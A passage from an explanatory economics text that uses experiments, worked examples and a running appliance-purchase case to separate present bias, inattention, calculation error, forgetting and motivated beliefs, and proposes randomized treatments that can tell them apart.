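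That percentage depends on the model as well as the experiment, whereas the effects of the bonus and the limits come directly from comparing randomly assigned groups. The experiment still shows how two biases in one activity can call for different remedies. Telling people that heavy use today makes tomorrow's use harder to resist could correct their inattention to habits, but it would do less for someone who already knows this and picks up the phone anyway.

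### Impatience as poor foresight

The gap that looks like β may also be the as-if discounting of Gabaix and Laibson, whose patient agents have poor foresight. Suppose that an agent's estimate of a reward contains random error whose variance grows in proportion to the delay t. She combines the estimate with her prior expectation, which is zero here for simplicity. The usual statistical rule for combining them gives her estimate a weight of

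D(t) = 1 / (1 + at),

where a is the error variance added per period divided by the variance of such rewards in general.

With a = 1 and time in years, a reward of 150 a year away counts as 75 on average, so the agent will usually prefer 100 now. If both rewards are delayed by ten more years, they count as about 9.1 for the 100 and 12.5 for the 150, and she will usually prefer to wait for the larger one. Her preference reverses as the rewards get closer, as a present-biased person's would.

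One test of present bias is whether people want to restrict their own future choices. Gabaix and Laibson point out that their agents don't want commitment, because they lack foresight rather than self-control. They would do better to wait and decide when they can see more clearly. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) recommends the same test for separating time preferences from uncertainty about the future. The people who capped their screen time look present-biased by this standard. The test is less informative about people who decline a commitment, because a naive present-biased person sees no need for one either.

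Gabaix and Laibson also predict that people discount less when they know the subject well or have more time to think, and more when something distracts them. If an experimenter tells people only the size of a future reward, and they still find it hard to picture what the money will do for them, the gap that looks like β will still partly reflect poor foresight.

### Impatience as a calculation error

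Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked whether people make seemingly impatient choices because delayed payments are hard to value. In ordinary discounting experiments, people are very impatient over short delays and much less so, per year, over long ones. To test whether this pattern appears even without a delay, the researchers gave 500 people problems that involved no waiting. A typical problem offered $50, shrunk by 4 percent 12 times and paid immediately. The right value is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.64, however patient a person is.

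People made the same errors as with real delays. They valued payments too little after a few rounds of shrinking and too much after many. After 84 rounds, the right value of $50 is only $1.62. When the researchers expressed the answers as annual discount rates, the implied impatience fell by 4.8 percentage points for each additional 12 rounds, compared with 5.6 points for each additional year in the questions about delay. They then fitted the β-δ model to the shrinking problems and obtained a β of 0.85. This can only reflect mistakes because the problems involved no delay, although many economists would take such a β as clear evidence of present bias.

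Other evidence supported the same conclusion. People who valued shrunken payments too low also tended to put low values on delayed ones (correlation 0.34). In a separate experiment with delayed payments, the estimated β was 0.87 for choices people felt sure about and 0.72 for choices they doubted. The pattern became stronger when the researchers wrote amounts or dates as awkward sums and imposed a time limit.

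Enke and colleagues found some present bias that calculation errors could not explain. They used a front-end delay, which moves both payments into the future by the same amount. A present-biased person becomes more patient when the earlier payment is no longer immediate. With real delays, the shift reduced measured annual impatience by about 4 percentage points, and an experiment with food-delivery vouchers gave nearly the same figure. In the shrinking problems, the equivalent shift increased measured impatience by almost 4 points. Front-end delays therefore seem to measure present bias without picking up these errors, but they show much less of it than the β-δ estimates suggest.

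This leaves a third possible explanation for the $16 gap in the appliance example. Buyers who know the saving may still misjudge what it is worth today, especially if it arrives in small amounts over many years. An experimenter could test this by calculating today's value for a random half of the informed buyers and showing them the result. If they buy more than the other half, calculation error explains part of the gap.

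### The dispute over what these tests show

Economists have since argued over the two tools that Enke and colleagues used, mostly in experiments about risk. Oprea had earlier compared lotteries with riskless versions, for example a 10 percent chance of $25 with 10 percent of $25 for certain, and found similar anomalies in both. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed his data and traced the similarity to the 75 percent of participants who had made errors on comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that his findings still hold among the other participants if one looks at average rather than median valuations.

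Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran new experiments on risky choice with more than 4,000 people. They found that anomalies in riskless problems mostly faded once people understood there was no risk. They also found that people who reported low confidence in a choice often did not think they could have chosen better. Many were unsure only because they could not know how the lottery would turn out.

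Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, repeated the survey about confidence with 206 people and added a follow-up question. In 74 percent of the cases where people gave the unpredictable outcome as their main reason for doubt, they said it made them unsure which option was best for them, which is the kind of doubt the original question was meant to measure. Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence does not always indicate a mistake. They base their conclusion about delayed money on the combination of confidence, inconsistent choices, the shrinking problems and the effect of added complexity.

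These exchanges weaken the case for treating low confidence alone, or a matching pattern in another task alone, as proof of error. They do not retest choices over time. The front-end delay did not affect both kinds of problem in the same direction, as it should have if people had confused shrinking with waiting.

Choices about work are further evidence of present bias, because people cannot store or borrow effort as they can money. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work began. He found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain than when it was risky. The formula βδΔ assumes β stays the same when people learn something. If Reddinger is right, a message that removes doubt about an immediate burden might also make people more eager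 to avoid it.

### Forgetting

A person who misses a deadline may have put the task off or forgotten it. Suppose that each day, a tenth of the people who still have an unsent rebate form send it in. This could happen because they all remember the form every day and one in ten sends it, or because half of them remember it on any given day and one in five of those sends it. Both explanations predict the same pattern of arrival dates. But if a researcher sends an unexpected reminder to a random group one morning, 20 percent of the group will send the form that day if they had been forgetting it, and 10 percent if they had been procrastinating.

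Ericson (2017), in *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination*, showed that reminders can backfire for people who are prone to both forgetting and procrastinating. Suppose a task takes $10 worth of effort today and brings $30 later, and a person with a β of 0.6 expects to do it tomorrow if she doesn't do it now. Doing it today is worth −10 + 0.6 × 30 = $8 to her. If she has only an even chance of remembering it tomorrow, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × (30 − 10) = $6, so she does it today. If somebody promises to remind her, waiting is worth $12, so she puts it off. A person without present bias would gain $20 by acting today and at most $20 by waiting, so the promise gives her no reason to delay.

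Researchers who want to measure forgetting should therefore send reminders without announcing them. They also learn little from giving reminders to people who ask for them. In Ericson's model, people without present bias can limit the harm from forgetting by setting up reminders, if this takes little effort, but present-biased people put off setting them up.

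## How a person with motivated beliefs responds to information

People sometimes forget, doubt or avoid a fact because it is unwelcome. A shopper who turned down an energy-efficient appliance last year may not want to hear that it would have saved her $40, because that would mean she chose badly. If she reads the label and persuades herself that the manufacturer exaggerates, her purchases look the same as those of someone who never read the label.

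### Why a false belief can be worth having

In standard theory, a belief is useful only because it helps a person choose well, so she never gains by being wrong. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole showed in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002) that present bias changes this. Suppose a training course takes $10 worth of effort today and brings $30 later if it goes well. A present-biased person who multiplies all future values by a β of 0.6 will start only if she puts her chance of success at about 56 percent or more, since 0.6 × 0.56 × 30 ≈ 10. A month earlier, the effort and the reward are both in the future, so β reduces them equally and she would want to start at any chance above 33 percent. If her real chance is 45 percent, overrating herself when the day comes makes her better off by her earlier standards, which gives her a reason to forget an old failure.

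In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker assume that people feel pleasure or dread about future events in advance. Someone who exaggerates her prospects enjoys the wait more but makes worse decisions. In their model, a little optimism usually makes her better off, because the added enjoyment grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while a small departure from the best decision does almost no harm.

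Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, drew on both ideas to model a person who may be about to receive an electric shock. The evidence supports a probability p that she is in danger, but she talks herself into a lower one:

p̂ = p − D/(M + 2λ).

Here D is the dread she would feel if she were certain of the danger, M is a prize for accurate beliefs, and λ is the mental effort that self-deception takes. Engelmann and colleagues assume that λ is higher when the evidence is clearer. If D is 10, λ is 25 and there is no prize, she lowers her belief by 10/50 = 0.2, for example from 50 to 30 percent. A prize of 50 would halve the distortion. Wishful thinking should therefore increase with dread and decrease with clearer evidence or a larger prize.

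### Paying to get away from the truth

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's *Wishful Thinking* (2019) brings this idea close to the theory of rational inattention. They measure the cost of self-deception by relative entropy, which is zero when a person believes what the evidence supports and grows as she moves away from it. With only two possibilities, she chooses p̂, her belief in the unwelcome one, to maximize

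c × (1 − p̂) − k × [p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))],

where c is the comfort of being sure that the unwelcome fact is false and k sets the cost of self-deception. Setting the derivative to zero gives

odds she believes = odds the evidence supports × exp(−c/k).

If c equals k, a person with motivated beliefs puts the odds of bad news at 37 percent of what they should be. If the evidence supports a 50 percent chance of bad news, she believes the chance is 27 percent. If it supports 90 percent, she believes 77 percent, and if it supports 99 percent, she believes 97 percent. If the evidence is conclusive, she cannot distort her belief at all.

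Matějka and McKay's rule for an inattentive person has the same exponential form as the rule for a wishful thinker. The inattentive person's effort brings her choices closer to the truth, so she becomes more accurate if that effort becomes easier. The wishful thinker becomes less accurate, because her effort takes her beliefs further from the truth.

A clear and credible message is easier to absorb and harder to deny, so it should improve accuracy under both theories. If a better label corrects people's beliefs, researchers therefore can't conclude that those people had merely been inattentive. They need a situation in which the two theories predict different behaviour.

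### Good news and bad news

One such difference is in how people respond to pleasant and unpleasant facts. In Thaler (2020), *Do People Engage in Motivated Reasoning...?*, a motivated reasoner updates her belief in a claim according to

log odds after = log odds before + weight of the evidence + motive.

The weight of the evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The motive is positive if the person wants the claim to be true. It is zero for a Bayesian, who updates her beliefs on new evidence exactly as the rules of probability require.

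Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she is good with money, and she would like it to be true. She takes a test on which a good result is three times as likely if she is good with money as if she isn't, and a bad result is three times as likely if she isn't. A Bayesian would move to 75 percent after a good result and 25 percent after a bad one. If the motive multiplies her odds of being good with money by 1.5, she moves to 82 percent or 33 percent instead, so good news raises her belief by 32 points and bad news lowers it by only 17. An inattentive person who gave the evidence half its weight would move to 63 percent or 37 percent, a change of 13 points in either direction.

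But this assumes that her wish biases how she reads each new message. The wish may instead have raised her belief to 60 percent long before the experiment. If that 1.5-fold increase in her odds is the wish's only effect, she again ends at 82 percent after good news or 33 percent after bad news. Good news now raises her belief by 22 points, and bad news lowers it by 27. A researcher looking for a weaker response to bad news would conclude that she has no motivated beliefs, although her belief is too optimistic at every stage.

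This may be one reason for the mixed evidence on unequal updating that Bolte and Fan (2022) describe in *Motivated Mislearning*. They also cite Drobner, who found that people favour good news more strongly when they don't expect to learn the truth at the end of the experiment.

### Unequal responses without a motive

The person who arrives at 60 percent raises a more serious problem, because her answers are identical to those of a Bayesian who had honest reasons for starting at 60. Andrew Little, a political scientist, has made the formal argument that a motivated reasoner can be observationally equivalent to a Bayesian with different prior beliefs.

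Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raise a related objection to experiments on political reasoning. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they want to be true, but also in what they already believe and whom they trust. An experimenter can randomize which message a partisan reads, but not her party or past experiences. If she accepts a message that favors her side and doubts one that favors the other, the cause may be her wishes or just her existing beliefs.

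Prior beliefs can also affect how much people trust a source, even when they reason correctly. Suppose that a consumer magazine is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss, and that it reports a large saving from the efficient appliance. A reader who was already 90 percent sure of the saving should now think there is a 64 percent chance that the magazine is reliable. A reader who gave the saving only a 10 percent chance should put it at 17 percent. The first reader ends up 96 percent sure of the saving, and the second 25 percent sure.

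Measuring people's beliefs about the saving before the treatment only partly answers this objection, because two people with the same estimate may differ in their confidence in it or their trust in the source. Engelmann and colleagues note that critics have raised a similar objection to well-known findings that people discount bad news about their own future.

### Messages that carry no information

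Thaler gave people messages that a Bayesian would ignore. He asked Americans online to guess facts such as the five-year survival rate of children with a form of leukemia. He asked for guesses they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, and paid them in a way that rewarded honest guesses. Each person then read either that the true answer was higher than her guess or that it was lower. The message was equally likely to come from True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. She had to estimate the probability that it came from True News.

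A person who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess should expect both True News and Fake News to send "greater" half the time. Neither message therefore gives her any evidence about its source, and she should still see a 50 percent chance that it came from True News, however unusual her prior beliefs about the answer. If she trusts "greater" more than "less" when she wants the answer to be higher, that preference is a likely reason.

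The study covered infant mortality, other people's happiness, leukemia, global poverty and deaths in war. The 1,030 participants who passed its checks put, on average, a 57.7 percent chance on good news being true and 58.5 percent on bad news. Both figures are above 50, so people trusted the messages a little too readily, but they did not favour the pleasant ones. Thaler had earlier used the same design for questions about politics and about people's own performance, and found motivated reasoning in both. In this study, he could rule out an effect of good news even half as large as those earlier effects.

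An average near zero could hide optimists and pessimists who cancel each other out. Thaler tested for this by comparing trust in Fake News and True News. Someone who has always leaned towards good news will by now hold beliefs that are too optimistic. A message that the truth is even better will then usually be false, but she will tend to believe it. A pessimist will likewise tend to believe false messages that the truth is even worse. A mixed population should therefore trust Fake News more than True News, but participants trusted the two almost equally. The one exception among the topics was global poverty, where participants trusted bad news 11 points more than good news. Thaler thinks this may be noise or may reflect a wish to feel better off than others.

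Thaler also asked a different group whether believing that the world is good for other people makes a person happier, and 69 percent thought so. In another survey, only 36 percent expected people to distort their reasoning in that direction, while 30 percent expected the opposite. Apparently, a belief can be pleasant without giving people a motive to reason towards it. This is evidence against the simplest theory, that people believe whatever makes them feel best, and Thaler suggests that the motive may be limited to beliefs that bear on self-image. The shopper in the appliance example is therefore more plausibly motivated by a wish to see herself as sensible with money than by how pleasant it is to believe a given fact about appliances.

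The method depends on people reporting their guesses accurately. Suppose someone modestly reports a lower test score than she expects, and privately thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she beat the score she reported. She would be right to give a message that she did better a 60 percent chance of being true, and a message that she did worse a 40 percent chance. Her answers would look motivated even though they weren't. Paying for good guesses limits this problem but can't rule it out.

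Bolte and Fan dealt with prior beliefs by using a matching control group. Participants took a short IQ test and then received two reports on whether they had scored in the top half, each correct two-thirds of the time. The second was equally likely to be a new report or a copy of the first, and participants had to judge which. Those who saw two flattering reports put the probability that the second was new about 4 percentage points higher than those who saw two unflattering ones.

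Some of this could be correct reasoning. A participant who is 70 percent sure that she is in the top half expects two independent reports to be flattering fairly often. She should therefore put a 38 percent chance on two flattering reports being independent and a 33 percent chance on two unflattering ones, a gap about as large as the one Bolte and Fan observed. So they gave other participants the same kind of reports about a ball drawn from a set of 20. If a participant had put a 70 percent chance on being in the top half, 14 of the 20 balls were marked "top". These people had the same priors, to the extent that their stated beliefs were accurate, but the reports could not flatter them, and they showed no such asymmetry.

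The difference between the groups is good evidence of a weak motive. It was too small to make participants' final beliefs about their own test results respond significantly differently to good and bad reports.

### Avoiding and forgetting unwelcome facts

A rationally inattentive person has no reason to refuse information that is free and takes no effort to absorb, because she can always ignore it. A motivated believer may have a reason. In the earlier example with D = 10 and λ = 25, suppose the evidence gives the person a 50 percent chance of having a disease, and a medical test would tell her for certain. Without the test she believes the chance is 30 percent, so she feels 3 units of dread and spends 25 × 0.2² = 1 unit of effort on self-deception, for a total of 4. With the test she feels 10 units of dread half the time and none the other half, or 5 on average. Unless the result would help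 her make better decisions, she would give up as much as 1 unit to avoid it.

Engelmann and colleagues cite research on people at risk of Huntington's disease, who are optimistic about their health and reluctant to get tested. They add that these data can't establish why these people are optimistic, since nobody varied their motives at random. Refusing to read a leaflet is even weaker evidence of motivated beliefs, because reading takes effort and an inattentive person may also refuse.

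People may read an unwelcome fact in an experiment but later forget it. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on their performance in an IQ test and studied their beliefs immediately and a month later. Positive feedback had a lasting effect on beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded. People also recalled negative feedback less well than positive feedback. Incentives for accurate beliefs reduced motivated reasoning.

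The effect of bad news can fade without motivated belief. People forget dull facts, and in Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's model they stop following a subject for a while after learning about it. In both cases, though, the effect of good news should fade too. The pattern also counts against the Bayesian objection, because a person with honest reasons to distrust negative feedback would have discounted it from the start instead of accepting it and then gradually returning to her earlier belief.

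The measured updating coefficient can depend on when researchers ask about beliefs. Suppose the shopper who turned down the appliance fully accepts the $40 saving when she reads about it, but a month later her estimate has fallen most of the way back to $11.50. A researcher who asks about her beliefs at the end of the survey will record a coefficient of 1 and classify her as inattentive. A follow-up survey would reveal the decline, and a comparison with people who received welcome news would help explain it.

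Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar found a different pattern in *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief-updating, and behavior*, which gave men and women feedback on tests of mathematics and verbal skill. Men were more optimistic before the feedback, and much of the gap remained a week later, especially among people who had received negative feedback. The researchers concluded that motivated reasoning did not explain their results well. Selective memory may therefore protect some beliefs about ability but not others.

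### Errors that disappear with the motive

A more direct way to detect a motive is to remove it and see whether behavior changes. Someone who can't add will make mistakes whoever receives the money, but someone who uses mistakes as an excuse should make fewer when they have nothing to excuse. Exley and Kessler (2024) tested this in *Motivated Errors*, using experiments with thousands of people.

In the simplest experiment in Exley and Kessler's 2019 working paper, people chose between money for themselves and money for a charity. The charity's money appeared either as 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents or as 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 + 0 cents. People chose the charity less often when the sum included the zero, but the zero made no difference when both options benefited charity. Exley and Kessler also asked people directly for the totals, and 98 percent of the answers were right, with or without the zero. These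 results suggest that people weren't confused by the longer sum or failing to read to the end.

A rationally inattentive person who cares little about charity might not bother to add up the charity's money. This could lead to careless choices, but it hardly explains why people become less generous when the sum includes a zero, which takes almost no effort to add.

The experiments also covered errors that people make without any selfish motive, such as correlation neglect (treating repeated information as if it were independent) and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull a judgment towards it). In a later draft reporting on 5,432 people, Exley and Kessler found that selfish motives could increase or reduce these errors. A researcher who sees such an error in ordinary choice data therefore can't tell how much of it comes from limited ability.

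These people may not have held false beliefs. Exley and Kessler think it unlikely that anybody believes the smaller of 400 and 200 is less than 200. Their participants seem to have acted confused because confusion gave them an excuse. If so, an information treatment would achieve little, because it would tell people a total they already knew. In the 2019 experiments, the usual remedies for honest mistakes, such as simplifying the decision or drawing attention to it, did not eliminate the errors. A researcher who used only an information treatment would probably classify these people as informed and selfish, which is partly right but misses that they gave more when they had no excuse.

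In *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) reproduced every reported result exactly from the original data and code. They could not fully check whether the findings hold under other analyses because some data on individual participants were missing.

### Waiting for an electric shock

Engelmann and colleagues used the threat of a shock, rather than generosity, to vary the motive. In their first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to report whether it tilted left or right. In some trials a left tilt brought a one-in-three chance of a mild but painful shock after a wait of up to eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. Participants' answers did not affect the shock, and accurate answers could win money, so the best strategy was to report what they saw.

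Participants judged 72.3 percent of the safe patterns correctly, compared with 68.6 percent of the dangerous ones. The gap was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns. For easier ones, it was about 2.5 points and not statistically significant. This fits the prediction that vague evidence allows more wishful thinking. Three online experiments then replaced the shock with a loss of money.

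| Task | Feared outcome | Participants | Gap in accuracy between safe and feared patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted pattern | Electric shock | 60 | 4.1 points |
| One tilted pattern | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 221 | 16.5 points |
| Eight tilted patterns in a row | Losing £1 | 426 | 4.3 points |
| Red and blue dots | Losing £1 | 407 | 8.5 points |

The design removes most of the Bayesian objection, because the same person judged the same kinds of pattern and only their meaning changed. A Bayesian could still be less accurate about dangerous patterns if her eye or mind produced more false alarms for one kind of pattern than for the other. But if she interprets her own perceptions correctly, her average belief that she has seen the dangerous pattern must equal its true frequency, which was 50 percent. In the shock experiment the average was 48.6 percent, a small but statistically significant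 shortfall.

Other predictions of the model did worse. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people report more anxiety but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking. Larger prizes for accuracy, up to 200 times the smaller ones, did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. People do not seem to weigh the comfort of a false belief against what they could lose by holding it as precisely as the formula for p̂ implies.

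Larger prizes did reduce wishful thinking among some people in the dot experiment. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether an array of 100 dots contained more red or more blue, and they could take longer or count the dots to improve their answers. Wishful thinking fell among those who responded to the larger prize by working harder and became more accurate. Apparently the money led them to gather better evidence, rather than to be more honest with themselves about the evidence they had. Zimmermann's incentives may have worked in a similar way, if people tried harder to remember their feedback. Paying for accurate answers in a survey may therefore not remove motivated beliefs, particularly if respondents have no way to check the facts.

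In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues described the money at stake as either a possible loss or a possible gain. People again showed wishful thinking when it was described as a loss, but were somewhat pessimistic when it was described as a gain. Earlier laboratory studies had mostly used gains, which may be why many of them found so little wishful thinking. If the same holds for shoppers, they may be more likely to deny a message that the standard appliance wastes $40 than a message that the efficient one saves $40.

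## Adding further randomized treatments to tell the explanations apart

Researchers cannot use a message about the $40 saving to distinguish present-biased buyers from buyers who dislike the appliance, or inattentive buyers from buyers with motivated beliefs who accept the correction. Petrov and Denny (2025), in *Information failures and energy labelling in large purchase decisions*, reviewed research on homes and vehicles and found it still unclear whether information alone can correct buyers' neglect of energy costs.

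The table shows the share of buyers who take the appliance under this message and under several further treatments. Each treatment changes only one thing.

| Explanation | No treatment | Compulsory message | Optional message | $20 deferred | Motive removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention: notices 29% of the saving | 30% | 88% | 30% to 88% | 30% | 30% |
| Present bias: β = 0.29 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 64% | 30% |
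| Motivated belief: "it saves $11.50" | 30% | 30% to 88% | 30% | 30% | 30% to 88% |
| Real dislike worth $28.50 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Present bias and motivated belief now each have a treatment, but dislike does not, so a researcher who relies on these treatments would infer dislike when all of them fail. But buyers might also fail to respond because of a bias that nobody tested for, such as miscalculating what the saving is worth today. A better test is to change whatever people are supposed to dislike. If they dislike the appliance because it is noisy, a silent version at the same price should raise their purchases to 88 percent and leave the other three groups at 30 percent.

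### Deferring the payment

Suppose a random half of buyers can take the appliance home now and pay the $20 when the savings arrive. A present-biased buyer then discounts the cost as well as the saving, so the purchase is worth 0.29 × (40 − 20), or about $5.80, and 64 percent buy. An inattentive buyer still sees the $20 and overlooks most of the saving. Deferral doesn't change how much a motivated believer thinks the appliance saves, or how much anyone dislikes it.

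A researcher can also combine the message with deferred payment. In an earlier example, the message raised purchases from 30 to 60 percent in two different cases. In the first, buyers had noticed 48 percent of the saving and had a β of 0.6. In the second, they had no present bias, had noticed 69 percent of the saving, and disliked the appliance by $16. Letting informed buyers also pay later raises purchases to 77 percent in the first case and leaves them at 60 percent in the second. Rodemeier and Löschel, in *Information Nudges, Subsidies, and Crowding Out of Attention*, combined treatments in this way in a large field experiment that randomized both subsidies for LED bulbs and information about the bulbs' savings.

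Letting people defer payment can make them look present-biased when they aren't. Anyone gains a little from an interest-free loan. At an interest rate of 5 percent, delaying a $20 payment by a year is worth about $1, enough to raise purchases from 30 to 32 percent. People who have no cash until payday gain much more. Researchers can deal with both problems by charging interest and giving every participant $20 in cash at the start.

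A deferred price may also be easier to overlook. Suppose an inattentive buyer notices only 29 percent of any amount that isn't on the price tag, and the shop takes the $20 off the tag because it isn't due yet. She now values the purchase at 0.29 × (40 − 20), as the present-biased buyer does, and the share of her group who buy also rises to 64 percent. The shop therefore has to display the $20 as prominently to people who pay later as to people who pay now.

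Even a well-run deferral treatment can't distinguish present bias from the poor foresight that Gabaix and Laibson model, so a researcher would still need to offer people a way to commit in advance.

### Letting people decide whether to know

Researchers can show the $40 to one random group, give a second group a sealed leaflet they can choose to open, and tell a third group nothing. Inattentive people will open the leaflet if they expect it to be worth the effort. Present-biased people and people who dislike the appliance already know what it says, so opening it makes no difference. Motivated believers have a reason to leave it sealed.

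Suppose that half of the second group open the leaflet. The purchase rate is 30 percent in the group told nothing, 55 percent in the group given the leaflet and 60 percent in the group required to read the message. The leaflet raised the purchase rate by 25 percentage points although only half the group read it, so it made the readers 50 points more likely to buy. Compulsory reading added only 5 points, all from the half who would have left the leaflet sealed, so it made those people 10 points more likely to buy. This calculation assumes that willing readers respond the same way whether or not they have a choice.

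Offering people money to open the leaflet, and testing whether they would pay to keep it sealed, helps to show why they leave it sealed. If effort is the only obstacle, they will open it for a payment that covers the effort, and they would not pay to keep it sealed.

The best-known experiments of this kind are about fairness. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) introduced a game in which a participant chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. In one version, another participant gets $1 if she takes the $6 and $5 if she takes the $5. In the other version, his two amounts are swapped, so the $6 option is better for both of them. The versions are equally likely, and she can find out for free which one applies before she chooses.

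Many participants chose not to find out the payoffs. They also took the $6 more often than people who had no way to avoid knowing them. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed these results in a double-blind experiment, in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. Avoidance was more common than selfishness among the informed, so some avoiders would probably have chosen fairly if they had known the payoffs. A rationally inattentive person who cares about fairness should want information that is free and could change her choice.

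Serra-Garcia and Szech (2022), in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, measured how strongly people want to stay ignorant. Each participant received an envelope that was equally likely to contain a $10 donation to a malaria charity or nothing. She could take $2.50 for herself or give the envelope to the charity, and she could open it before deciding. The researchers varied the price of opening it, from charging participants $2 to paying them $2.

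Among participants recruited online, 18 percent wanted to open the envelope when doing so cost 10 cents, and 55 percent did when they received 10 cents for it. In a second sample, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the share rose from 47 to 80 percent. Many people therefore preferred not to know but would open the envelope for very little money.

Some participants played a version in which the envelope might contain money for themselves. This version took the same effort, but the change from a small charge to a small payment had significantly less effect than in the charity version. Online participants would pay an average of 83 cents to learn whether an envelope held $10 for them, and 40 cents to avoid learning whether it held $10 for charity. Those who paid to stay ignorant did not finish any sooner, so they were probably not just saving time.

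Small payments also changed who looked. Among online participants who looked and found a donation, 87 percent gave it to the charity if they had paid 10 cents to look, 74 percent if looking was free, and 51 percent if they had received 10 cents to look. A researcher who pays people to read about the appliance may attract readers who care less about what the information says. If few of them then buy the appliance, that doesn't show that the information has little effect on people who read it without payment.

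Moral appeals had less effect than money. Some participants read that more than 70 percent of people thought it wrong to take the $2.50 without looking, or that more than 70 percent thought it right to look. Neither message significantly changed how many people wanted to open the envelope. How the choice is set up may matter more. Serra-Garcia and Szech cite an experiment by Grossman in which the share of people who stayed ignorant fell from 25 to 3 percent when looking became the default. But a default can work by overcoming laziness or inattention, so this result doesn't establish that people had been protecting a belief.

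### What people would pay for energy information

Rational inattention makes a more exact prediction about priced information. On average, people who would pay $1 more for a fact should benefit from it by $1 more, once researchers allow for the effort of reading it. In *Do Consumers Acquire Information Optimally?*, La Nauze and Myers (2023) tested this with 1,902 American adults.

Participants chose between 12 LED bulbs and 24 halogen bulbs at 17 different relative prices. They then stated what they would pay, or would need to receive, to see the bulbs' lifetime costs. A random price determined who saw this information, which was that the LEDs would cost $60 less to use over ten years. All participants then chose between the bulbs again. One in ten won a prize that depended on their choices, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

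La Nauze and Myers measured the value of the information to each person by how much it improved her choices, judged by what she would pay after reading it. Suppose someone would pay $5 extra for the LEDs before reading and $25 extra afterwards. If the LEDs cost $15 more, the information makes her switch to them, and she gains $25 − $15 = $10. If they cost $2 or $40 more, she makes the same choice either way and gains nothing. The value of the information to her is the average gain over all 17 prices.

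The people who saw the information would have paid $23.92 for it on average, and it was worth $8.36 to them. This gap exaggerates how much people in general overvalue information, because those who would pay most were most likely to see it. Many also named sums above $10, where their answers were hypothetical. The relationship between the two amounts is more informative. Each extra dollar people would pay was associated with only 4 cents of extra value, and people who would pay nothing still gained about $7.50 on average. Leaving out the hypothetical answers did not significantly change this result.

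Effort doesn't explain the result either. La Nauze and Myers measured it by asking how much participants would need to be paid to read similar facts about obsolete bulbs, which could not help them choose. Accounting for this effort did not meaningfully change the result. The number of light sockets in a person's home made no difference either, which counts against the idea that people wanted the information for later purchases.

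People who initially preferred halogens were more likely to undervalue the information, whether or not they were wrong about the bulbs' costs. So were people in strongly Republican counties, perhaps because the Trump administration had publicly opposed limits on inefficient bulbs. La Nauze and Myers consider these patterns consistent with motivated reasoning, but they did not randomize participants' tastes or politics. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that people misjudge the value of information than that they do so to protect a belief.

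If people misjudge the value of information, paying them to read it may help. La Nauze and Myers calculated that the best payment for reading the information was about $9, and that the best discount on a $20 package of LEDs was about $12. The payment raised estimated welfare by 43 percent more than the discount did. Six months earlier, they had put that advantage at only 10 percent, so its size seems to depend heavily on the details of the calculation. The payment does better because people who read the information can still choose halogens if they prefer them, whereas a discount also attracts some people who would be better off with halogens. The Australian state of Victoria tried a similar policy in 2023, offering households $250 to compare electricity plans on a government website.

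### Choosing for a stranger

A researcher can remove a motive by asking a random half of participants to choose for a stranger instead of themselves. Motivated believers then have no past purchase to defend. If they know the evidence and were only avoiding its implications for themselves, their estimate of the saving should return to $40 and their purchase rate for the stranger should reach 88 percent. If their wishes shaped the belief long ago, they may use the same $11.50 estimate for the stranger, and their purchase rate may stay at 30 percent.

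The researcher can pay advisers for accurate judgments so that they take the stranger's interests seriously. Participants who choose for themselves must receive the same bonus, since it may lead inattentive people to read more carefully. If only the advisers received it, inattentive advisers might improve and look like motivated believers.

Choosing for someone else may also weaken present bias, because the adviser doesn't pay the $20 today. If she counts the stranger's saving in full, purchases in the present-biased group also rise from 30 to 88 percent. An adviser who dislikes the appliance may also recommend it if she thinks the stranger won't mind it. In the table, advisers choose as if the stranger shared their tastes and impatience, which real advisers may not do.

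One remedy is to ask people to choose and also to estimate the saving, both for their own home and for an otherwise identical home that belongs to a stranger. Present-biased people and people who dislike the appliance know that it saves $40, and should say so for both homes. Inattentive people should underestimate the saving for both. Only motivated believers should give a low figure for their own home and a higher one for the stranger's.

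Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested why people avoid information in Dana, Weber and Kuang's game. In their control condition, the money that would have gone to the person choosing went to another participant, so she had no selfish choice to excuse by staying ignorant. The options, the information and when she could see it stayed the same.

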